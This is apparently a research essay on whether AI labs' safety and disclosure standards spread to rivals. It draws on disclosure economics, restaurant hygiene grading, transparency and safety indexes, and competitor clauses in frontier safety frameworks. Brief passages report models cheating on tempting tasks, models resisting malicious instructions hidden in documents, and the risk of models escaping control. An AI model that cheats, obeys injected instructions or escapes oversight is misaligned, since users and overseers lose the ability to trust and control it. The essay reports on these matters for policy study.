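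They also fitted the model to managers' forecasts of their companies' earnings. The managers had published a good deal of bad news, which a model with one fixed cost would rule out. The estimated costs of publishing were high on average and varied widely between firms. AI labs also publish unflattering results in their system cards. This doesn't necessarily mean that a lab has nothing worse to hide, since it may just have a lower cost of publishing.

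Bertomeu and colleagues also have a more encouraging result, which is that every firm may disclose even when disclosure is costly, contrary to what many accountants and economists assume. If very bad outcomes are common enough, the best silent firm is always so much better than the average silent firm that it will pay to disclose. This can repeat until no firm is silent. In the example with scores from 0 to 100, the silent group can't be all that bad, because nothing scores below 0. Buyers who thought a silent lab's model might ruin them would penalise silence far more heavily.

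### What a leader can change

The format of disclosure is the easiest thing for a leading lab to change. A lab that publishes a clear system card gives its rivals headings to use, and if it also releases its tests, they can run them without designing their own. But a template reduces only the work of preparing the document. A rival can still be sued over what the document reveals, and its competitors can still learn how far its research has got.

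A leading lab can also make rivals' claims of ignorance less believable. If it shows that a test takes two weeks and a modest amount of compute, a rival that says it doesn't know the answer will look evasive. In Dye's model, this corresponds to lowering the share of labs that buyers think are untested. The approach works less well for tests that need months of laboratory work or give ambiguous results even to the lab that pioneered them.

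Buyers' expectations probably matter most, given how much silence the trusting buyers allow in the table. A leader's sales staff can tell large customers what to ask for, and a customer who has seen one good system card will find it odd when the next supplier has none. But the experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that people may need repeated feedback about what silent firms were hiding before they become suspicious enough. A company will soon get that feedback if its chatbot keeps giving customers bad legal advice, but buyers can't rely on repeated experience to learn about the risk of a catastrophe.

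Expectations can also matter because the same market can sometimes settle on either full disclosure or partial silence. Bertomeu and colleagues argue for the outcome most favourable to silent firms, because a manager can offer investors a reasonable interpretation of the silence. By that argument, full disclosure happens only when no other outcome is possible, so a leader may not be able to move such a market towards openness.

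A leader can't improve a rival's test results or make buyers care about safety. In the example with a cost of 10 and no trusting buyers, buyers valued each point of the score at one unit of money. If they value it at only half a unit, the cutoff doubles to 40. If they value it at less than a fifth of a unit, no lab publishes, because even a lab with a perfect score would gain less than the 10 it has to spend. A standard format that lowered the cost to 2 would lead some labs to publish again. But if buyers put no value on safety, no format will bring about voluntary disclosure, and only something outside the market, such as a law, could make labs publish.

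### Do AI buyers reward safety?

Companies that put a language model into their products have some reason to pay for a safer one, since they suffer when it makes mistakes in front of customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms, for example travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs but sometimes causes an accident, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking.

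The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, decides how much further safety training to do on its own data, and competes for customers. Only the agencies bear the cost of accidents, but a safer model saves them money, and the provider can bargain for a share of that saving in its fee.

Competing agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others, but for the industry as a whole that gain mostly cancels out. Suppose there are three agencies, their services are halfway between unrelated and identical, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents. Tsoy's formulas then give about 29% more safety data than would maximise industry profit. The best amount for the industry and its customers together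 is higher, at about 41% above the profit-maximising level. Competition can also reduce investment in safety, by lowering the profits that pay for it.

The provider may underinvest in safety training because it bears the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit. Suppose the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the agencies pay a subscription and do some safety training of their own, and the provider needs four times as much data to do twice as much good. The provider then collects only about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise industry profit. The agencies as a group would be willing to pay it to do more, but they negotiate one at a time, and each would benefit from improvements the others paid for.

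This gives a lab some commercial reason to be reliable, but less than its customers would collectively like. The result is only partly relevant to whether one lab's high standard affects another's, because Tsoy's main model has a single provider. The model also assumes that the agencies know how much safety training the provider has done when they bargain over the fee, which is the kind of information disclosure is supposed to provide. If they didn't know, the provider would have less to gain from the training.

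Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only frequent, less serious errors that more training data can reduce. A travel agency will pay to avoid a complaint about a refund, but it has much less reason to pay for an AI model that is harder to misuse in making a biological weapon, since most of the victims would never have dealt with the agency. Tsoy's analysis is theoretical and uses no data on what AI buyers pay, but it suggests that they will pay for safety when it saves them money.

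### The restaurant experiment

Los Angeles restaurants are a test of what happens when buyers can suddenly see quality. In November 1997, a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. Within two months, the county had begun issuing a grade card after every health inspection. A score of 90 to 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C, while anything lower got a card showing the number. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but customers hadn't seen the results in the window.

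Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card immediately. Others took months to adopt the rule, and until then each restaurant could choose whether to display it. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used this difference in timing, along with the random timing of inspections, to estimate the cards' effects. They combined inspection records with tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants.

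Hygiene scores rose by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, where restaurants had to post their grade cards, and by 3.25 points where posting was voluntary. Before the cards, a change in a restaurant's hygiene had no detectable effect on its revenue. Under mandatory posting, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. An A was worth nearly $15,000 a year to an average restaurant, which gave owners a reason to improve hygiene.

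Jin and Leslie warn against reading the small gap between voluntary and mandatory posting as evidence of unravelling. Restaurants that could choose probably expected their city to make posting compulsory soon, and may have started to prepare. Customers also don't seem to have treated a missing card as bad news, since the revenue figures show that restaurants with a B or a C did about as well as those with an A where posting was voluntary. Jin and Leslie think this is because the news coverage had emphasised compulsory posting, so customers who saw no card assumed that the inspector hadn't been yet. Low-graded restaurants could therefore pass as uninspected, which is almost exactly the obstacle Dye described.

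A later scheme in Maricopa County, Arizona, is a clearer test. The county introduced grade cards in 2011 and let restaurants decide whether to take part. According to the American Economic Association, Jin, Leslie and three co-authors found that many of the best restaurants chose not to disclose their results. In the basic theory, those restaurants should disclose first because they have the most to gain.

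The way information is presented also affects buyers. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the city of San Francisco and the review site Yelp, found that when hygiene scores appeared on restaurants' Yelp pages, purchase intentions fell by 12% at restaurants with low scores compared with the others. A prominent alert reduced them by a further 9%, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get a second. The alert used the same low-score threshold and mainly made the poor result harder to miss. This supports the idea that a leader can influence a market by improving the format of disclosure, provided that buyers see it when they are choosing.

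### Did fewer people fall ill?

Higher scores don't prove that kitchens were cleaner. After the cards arrived, the number of restaurants scoring exactly 90 jumped, and Jin and Leslie thought the most plausible reason was that inspectors were overlooking a violation to turn an 89 into an A. They therefore checked hospital records, which showed that admissions for food-related digestive illness in 1998 fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. After allowing for other differences, they estimated that mandatory posting had reduced these admissions by 20%.

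Nearly 30 jurisdictions later adopted restaurant grades. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) report that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the debates they identified. The researchers had planned to build on that finding in their own trial in Seattle, but after collecting hospital data for 1983 to 2009, where the original study covered only 1995 to 1999, they found that the fall in illness probably had another cause.

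A huge salmonella outbreak, apparently traced to one large egg ranch, had hit Southern California. Cases in Los Angeles peaked in 1994 and were already declining when the county introduced restaurant grade cards. In Orange County, which had no cards, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Northern California had largely escaped the outbreak, so comparing Los Angeles with the whole state made an ordinary recovery look like an effect of the cards.

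Ho and colleagues checked this with a placebo test. They ran the original model as if the other Southern California counties had introduced grades in 1998, although none had changed its grading. The model still produced an estimated fall of about 24% in hospital admissions there, compared with 27% in Los Angeles when they repeated the original analysis on their version of the data.

Ho and colleagues also found a fault in the model itself. It forced food-related illnesses and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles to follow the same trend, although one was falling and the other rising. When they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison, the estimated effect of mandatory posting over the original period was zero. Compared with the whole of California, the corrected model still showed a fall of about 18% in the illnesses that Jin and Leslie had chosen,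 but that fall was no longer statistically significant when Ho and colleagues added campylobacter, a common infection that the first study had left out.

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, argued that admissions had declined in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They acknowledged that the decline was not significant when compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the cards might also have affected neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the effect disappears when the data include just two more years from before the cards. They added that spillovers would also undermine the original study, because it relied on comparing neighbouring cities.

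The critics seem to be right, since a 20% effect that appears equally where no cards were introduced isn't good evidence that the cards worked. But Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the Los Angeles cards still support the claim that customers respond to a simple grade and that businesses respond by raising it. It is much less certain that the higher grades meant fewer sick people. AI labs could likewise respond to a visible safety score by doing better on the tests without reducing the harm that the tests were meant to predict.

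### Kitchens are easier to check than labs

The theory of unravelling assumes that a firm can stay silent but can't lie. A kitchen grade comes fairly close to meeting this assumption. An inspector from outside the business looks at the kitchen and deducts fixed amounts from 100: 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches, 2 for a toilet that works but is dirty. A second inspector could check the same things. Every restaurant in the county is graded on the same scale, so a customer can compare two of them without knowing anything about hygiene.

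Outsiders can check some of what a lab publishes. They can see whether it released a system card with its model, and they can ask the model dangerous questions to see whether it answers. If a lab makes claims like these, its rivals' silence may well count against them.

A claim that the remaining risk of catastrophe is low is much harder to check. The risk depends on what thousands of people will try to do with the model over the following months, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. The lab usually chooses the tests and writes up the results itself. Labs have no common scale for measuring this risk, and a reassuring result may only mean that the test was too easy. If a careless lab can make the same claim in the same words, buyers learn little from it, so the careful lab gains little by making it. Its rivals then don't need to stay silent, because they can publish a confident document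 too.

Outcomes can't show which labs are careful either, or at least not in time. In a typical year of the original study, Los Angeles had over 200 hospital admissions for salmonella and about 1,700 laboratory-confirmed cases. Even with all those data, researchers were still arguing two decades later about whether the grades had prevented any illness. There are no such data for catastrophes caused by AI, and a lab that takes reckless risks may look as safe as a careful one until something goes wrong.

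An outside evaluator with access to a lab's internal evidence could make the lab's claims more like a restaurant inspection grade. But *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Ho, examined more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found flaws in how officials designed and applied the grades. In New York, inspectors differed so much that Ho doubted the grades were reliable.

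## What transparency scores show about leaders and followers

Since October 2023, academic researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores how much AI labs disclose. It covers developers of foundation models, which are large general models that other companies can build products on. Its three editions allow a rough test of the race to the top. If one company's openness puts pressure on the others, their scores should rise after the leader's does.

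### How the scoring works

The index has 100 indicators. Each is a question about one thing a company might disclose, and the company gets a point for each sufficient answer. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens after release, such as how the developer enforces its rules on misuse. A company can earn a point by publishing a bad result, because the score measures disclosure, not safety.

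For the first edition, the researchers searched for what companies had already published. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports answering every indicator, so companies could reveal things they had never made public. In 2025 they asked 23 companies for reports and only seven agreed, so they wrote the reports for six more, including Anthropic. An AI agent that searched alongside them found relevant information they had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company. If specialists overlook that much, an ordinary customer is unlikely to know what a lab has disclosed.

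Two researchers scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89% of the 1,300 judgements and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then saw its draft score and could correct it or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly 10 points.

### Three editions

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while the top score rose from 54 to 85 to 95. The 2025 edition differs so much from the earlier ones that the averages are a poor guide to whether most companies became more open and then more secretive while the leader kept improving.

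Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers reworked 36, wrote 55 new ones, and deliberately made some harder. Previously, a developer could earn a point for a vague account of its model's abilities, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

The set of companies scored also changed. Nine appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell by only 5 or 6 points, so about two-thirds of the overall fall comes from scoring different companies. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22. Among the nine, Meta and the French developer Mistral lost a combined 66 points. The other seven gained about 2 points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, outweighed smaller losses elsewhere.

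| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | not scored | 56 | 72 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Mistral | not scored | 55 | 18 |

Some of the decline reflects a real drop in disclosure. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing supplier in 2024 but didn't name a supplier in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's fall is harder to interpret because its 2024 score was for a model that anyone could download, while its 2025 score was for a closed one.

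Harder indicators might explain why most scores fell, but not why companies' scores moved so far apart. Each year, IBM and Meta were scored on the same indicators as each other, yet the gap between them grew from 4 points in 2024 to 64 points a year later.

### Did the leader pull anyone up?

IBM earned all 34 points for what goes into a model, and across the whole index it disclosed six things that no other company did. The sharp falls in Meta's and Mistral's scores in the same edition are weaker evidence against a race to the top than they seem, because no company could have been responding to IBM's score of 95. Companies wrote their 2025 reports in May and June, and the researchers published the results in December.

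The score rivals could see was the previous leader's 85, published in May 2024. Over the following year, seven of the nine companies scored in both editions lost points. Leaders don't necessarily keep up their own standard either. Meta came first in 2023 with 54, but two years later it was last among the six companies scored every time.

Only another edition can show whether anyone responded to IBM. None had appeared by 13 October 2026, when the Brazilian magazine Exame still reported the third edition as the current one in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Even if scores rise, IBM may not be the reason. Wan and colleagues expect companies to disclose more about training data because European law now requires it.

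IBM may also be the wrong kind of leader, because it doesn't compete at the frontier. It put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. The developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it, and they have more to lose from disclosure. Google told the researchers that competitors could combine its computing figures with other details to work out its methods.

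Wan and colleagues conclude that openness is largely a choice, because scores for what goes into a model range from 0 to 34. That is true in the sense that nothing prevents a company from disclosing a great deal. But IBM has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI does, so IBM's score doesn't show that a frontier lab could disclose as much without serious harm. Still, some secrecy at the frontier is probably more convenient than necessary. Anthropic and Google both cite security as a reason for withholding some information, yet both disclose enough about how they protect their models from theft to earn the point for it.

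### The large labs in the middle

Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. They took five of the six places from fourth to ninth among the 13 companies, and DeepSeek took the other, between OpenAI and Meta. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have no incentive to be highly transparent. The researchers know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

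The earlier scores fit that explanation. The gap between the highest and lowest of the five companies' scores was 42 points in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Their average rose from 38 to 50, then fell to 38. The companies have become more alike without becoming more open, although the change from 2024 to 2025 is uncertain because the indicators were revised. Amazon gained the most in 2024, rising from 12 to 41, while OpenAI, which already had 48, gained one point. This could be because companies mainly wanted to avoid the lowest scores, or because the first points are the easiest to earn.

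Anthropic and OpenAI are direct rivals, so comparing them is a better test than comparing IBM and Meta. OpenAI earned 35 points in 2025, and Anthropic earned 33 of those points plus 13 others. The two points that OpenAI earned and Anthropic did not were for its terms for rewarding people who report flaws in its models and its policy on deleting users' data.

Such a large overlap could come from imitation or from shared customers and regulators, so the changes over time are more informative. OpenAI led Anthropic by 12 points in 2023. Anthropic led by 2 points in 2024 and by 11 in 2025, when both scores fell but OpenAI's fell more. At least by this measure, OpenAI did not disclose more after Anthropic overtook it.

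Despite its lead, Anthropic earned no more than 3 of the 34 points for data, computing and other inputs, and it replied that the information was proprietary for 27 indicators. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI led the other on risks and safeguards, the subjects closest to safety. Only these two companies, IBM and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported risk tests when they released their models. Anthropic and OpenAI also published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Google and Meta did neither, so these two practices had not spread to the rest of the frontier by mid-2025.

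By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues explain that good results on those tests help sell a model, while reporting its risks could expose the company to lawsuits.

### Customers and paperwork

The companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest. IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon averaged 68, compared with about 30 for companies that sell to both businesses and consumers, and 22.5 for the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers, who take on some of a model's risks, have more use for information about data and safeguards than people who only chat with the model.

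That would support the idea that disclosure spreads when buyers ask for it. But Amazon scored only 39, and one company refused to take part because it thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for firms that sell to businesses. The group also has just four companies, three of them far from the frontier, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from their customers and how much from having fewer secrets to protect.

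A stock-market listing doesn't explain the scores. The five companies that were listed or part of listed groups (Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM and Meta) averaged 46, compared with 37 for the other eight, but the listed companies' average falls to 34 without IBM.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. This is partly because only the company knows some of the answers, such as how it divides its computing power between teams. Companies willing to write a report may also be more open to begin with. On six indicators that outsiders could check from public material alone, they averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so a good part of a high score comes from filling in the report.

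The researchers supplied sample answers in 2025, and almost every IBM answer followed the samples' format. A company could also earn a point by saying it lacked a piece of information and naming the supplier that had it. IBM's score is still meaningful because the company published facts that outsiders had no other way to learn. But an equally open rival with a busier staff would have scored lower. Anthropic may have lost points this way, since it didn't write its own report, though it discussed its draft score at length with the researchers.

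### The ranking as a source of pressure

The clearest increase in disclosure came in 2024, when researchers scored companies on the same 100 indicators as the year before. Every company they had scored in 2023 published something new, and companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several disclosed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Some set up internal procedures for answering the researchers.

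The index almost certainly caused the new disclosures, because they appeared in reports that the companies wrote for it. The pressure came from researchers who sent each company a list of questions and published the answers side by side. This would have worked in much the same way without an outstanding leader, though the comparison may have embarrassed companies near the bottom.

In 2025, Wan and colleagues reported a similar effect on security disclosure. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration to protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing about how they did so by the end of 2024, according to an earlier study. In the 2025 index, eight of the 13 companies disclosed their measures, some because the researchers had asked.

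This kind of pressure works only while companies cooperate. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to write reports in 2024, and 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and the researchers left them out of the ranking. A company that expects a poor score may therefore do better to refuse, unless it is prominent enough for the researchers to score it anyway. Refusing would hurt the company if buyers treated a missing score as bad news, but the fall in participation suggests that few companies expect buyers to do so.

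### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce extreme risks from technology, grades a broader range of behaviour. The summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators. Seven outside experts read the published evidence and the companies' survey answers, then give grades from A to F in six areas. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages their grades. The institute says it aims to create "reputational pressure" by making safety practices visible and comparable.

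| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D− | F |
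| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | D− | F |

The gap between first and last place widened from the first edition to the second, even excluding Mistral. Anthropic's grade stayed the same. Of the seven companies behind it that the experts graded both times, four dropped, two stayed the same and only Meta rose.

Over a longer period the followers look better. In the first edition, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to the IEEE Spectrum article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Since then OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reached a C, and Meta a D+. If Anthropic has led any companies to improve, it is probably these three, its large American competitors. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the big American labs published fuller safety frameworks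 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The law would have affected them at about the same time whatever Anthropic did.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got their best grade for information sharing. Their grades for existential safety, which covers preparations for keeping very powerful AI under control, were far lower. Companies seem to follow a leader's example most readily in publishing documents, but even there Meta and the companies below it are well behind.

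Max Tegmark, the institute's president, doesn't seem to think a ranking is enough. In an interview that Magzter carried in December 2025, he blamed the lack of regulation for putting the companies in "a race to the bottom against each other". Readers also can't tell much from his institute's grades about how a particular model behaves. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades combine technical assessment with governance and transparency, and don't certify that a model is safe in use.

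Late in 2026 the safety company Gray Swan launched a ranking based on tests of the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on 0.8% of the tasks designed to tempt it, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other Google models came first in resisting malicious instructions hidden in a document. A company can't improve these results by filling in a form, and buyers can compare them directly. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the results will start a "race to the top", but the ranking is too new to show whether rivals respond.

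Rankings also do little to stop a leader from lowering its own standard. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. The institute's reviewers told Anthropic to restore its promise, but Anthropic still came first. A leader can loosen its commitments and keep its place when its closest rivals loosen theirs too.

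## How safety frameworks spread among AI labs, and how they weakened

Frontier safety frameworks are the clearest case of labs copying a rival, and they also contain the promises that the leading labs have loosened. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. By early 2026, GovAI counted 11 other companies with similar frameworks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) had listed 13 organisations in October 2025, including Anthropic. The two counts probably agree, since one of the 13, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a research institute rather than a company.

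### What the followers copied

At least six labs have frameworks that allow for some comparison with rivals' models. The table shows when each of these labs first published a framework and when it added this provision.

| Lab | First framework | Comparison with rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Emergencies only in 2023, much broader from October 2024 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | April 2025 |
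| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | From the start |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | From the start |
| Amazon | February 2025 | From the start |

The labs that followed Anthropic adopted its basic design of capability thresholds, tests and matching safeguards, but not all of them were as strict. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model crosses the lowest weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Meta's "critical" threshold covers only a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model.

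Suppose two labs each release a model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. Both cross Anthropic's threshold, but neither necessarily crosses Meta's, because an attacker without access to one could use the other. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applies its definition. Microsoft and Amazon also judge a model partly by how much it adds to the tools people can already get.

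### Anthropic's example and the governments' deadlines

In September 2023, the British government also asked the leading labs to publish their safety policies as it prepared for its AI summit at Bletchley Park. On 26 October, OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework, and the next day the British government released the labs' answers. OpenAI's framework came three months after Anthropic's, but also shortly after the British request.

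The two explanations overlap. The guidance that British officials issued before the summit began with "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the name of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's idea may have reached its rivals partly through officials who had adopted it.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before an AI summit in Seoul. At that summit, 16 companies, including all six in the table, promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds.

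Anthropic's policy had been public for eight months when Meta, Microsoft and Amazon made their promise in Seoul. All three waited until the month of the deadline to publish anything comparable, so the promise explains their timing much better than competition does. Anthropic's influence is easier to see in the content of the frameworks, since GovAI reports that many companies modelled theirs on Anthropic's policy.

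Ten of the 13 organisations on the list by Williams and colleagues were among the original signatories in Seoul. IBM and Mistral also signed but aren't on the list, so a promise to governments didn't guarantee a framework for catastrophic risk. IBM's later first place in the transparency index didn't depend on having one.

### System cards that came late

By spring 2025 most of the large American labs had a framework, but several were becoming less reliable about publishing system cards. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first model card about three weeks later, explaining that the release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card in August, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised it.

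Each lab decided for itself what counted as a release or a frontier model. People could use Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 for weeks before Google and xAI published their own accounts of the models' risks. Public criticism may have helped get xAI to publish its model card, but the card came too late for people who had already decided to use Grok 4.

### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause lets a lab lower its safeguards because of what a rival has done. Anthropic's 2023 policy had a very narrow one. The company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example to stop a reckless developer who was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting government authorities.

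In October 2024 Anthropic broadened this greatly. It wrote that if another developer had passed or was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

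Google's February 2025 version was vaguer. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that sentence in September 2025 but kept the option of adjusting its security if a model's abilities are much the same as those of less protected models that the public can already use.

OpenAI's April 2025 clause has the most conditions. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards once it can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It must first judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

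Anthropic broadened its clause four months before Google introduced one and six months before OpenAI did. No government had asked for such a clause, so the order is somewhat better evidence of imitation here than for the frameworks themselves. If Google and OpenAI did copy Anthropic, they copied a clause that permits a lab to do less. But the labs may also have drawn on a common source. In a September 2024 essay, Karnofsky recommended that safety commitments include "escape clauses" for this situation and pointed readers to METR's suggested wording.

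### How small increases add up

The case for a competitor clause is that a safeguard achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Williams and colleagues accept that this sounds reasonable, but argue that dropping the safeguard leaves the total risk unchanged only under conditions that often don't hold.

Accidents are the easiest example. Suppose a careless lab has 10 million users and its model seriously harms one in every 100,000, or 100 people. A careful lab has 50 million users and its model harms one in a million, or 50 people. If the careful lab lowers its safeguards to its rival's level, its model will harm 500 people, and the total for both labs will quadruple from 150 to 600.

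Misuse can increase too. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest safeguards and may use the best-known one. Two models with different strengths may also be more useful to an attacker together than either is alone. Williams and colleagues also give the example of two models that each have a 1% chance of escaping control. Having both could roughly double the overall probability of an escape.

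Even if every lab judged each case honestly, the increases could add up. Suppose each lab compares its next model with the riskiest one already on the market and accepts an extra 10% of risk. After ten releases, each 10% riskier than the last, the newest model would be about 2.6 times as risky as the original. If the labs had compared every release with the original instead, the second would have failed the test because it was 21% riskier. Williams and colleagues call this gradual erosion a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also describe a sudden version, in which one lab drops its safeguards and several others follow at once.

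OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival only slightly limits how far it can lower its safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could reduce its own substantially and still be more protective, though it would also have to show that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

To properly use a clause that lets it relax its safeguards in response to a rival, a lab has to know how capable the rival's model is and how well the rival protects it. A lab can be unsure even about its own model, as Anthropic was about Claude Opus 4, and it knows much less about a rival's, partly because labs keep some safeguards secret. A lab that wants to relax its safeguards also has an incentive to assume the worst of its rivals. Clear published evidence of a rival's safeguards makes that assumption harder to defend, which gives labs a practical reason to disclose even if no customer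 reads the disclosure.

Williams and colleagues point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also suggest that a lab might be liable if it recognised a risk, introduced a safeguard and later removed it, because it could no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable. This risk of liability may make a lab reluctant to use its clause, but it also gives labs a reason not to make strict promises.

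### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Anthropic had described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. It removed that language in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

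GovAI notes that the competitor clause had already made every commitment in the old policy conditional in principle. The larger change is that Anthropic now starts from the safeguards it thinks it can manage alone and promises to go further if others do or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it started from strict future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals didn't have them. Anthropic kept the protections already in place.

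The default matters because labs know little about each other. The old policy kept the stricter safeguards in force when nobody could tell what rivals were doing, whereas the new one leaves them as recommendations to the industry.

Version 3.1 followed in April and lists three situations in which Anthropic must do more because of how it compares with competitors. Two concern models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research.

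- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The obligation ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All the relevant competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and will delay its own models until it does.
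- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If the safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a comparable or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it. It doesn't promise to delay a model for this purpose.

The last of these is a written promise to take part in a race to the top, and GovAI encourages other companies to make the same one. But it excludes any safeguard that would burden Anthropic much more than the competitor. A single company at that level that isn't careful can also cause the commitment to match careful competitors to fail. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies, a weakness its new promises share with the old clauses.

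Anthropic accepted new duties to explain itself in exchange for the looser promises. Its risk reports must cover released models and any internal models that pose significant additional risks. Anthropic must disclose when it considers the absolute risk of its models significant, even when other companies' models add more. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on a comparison with rivals.

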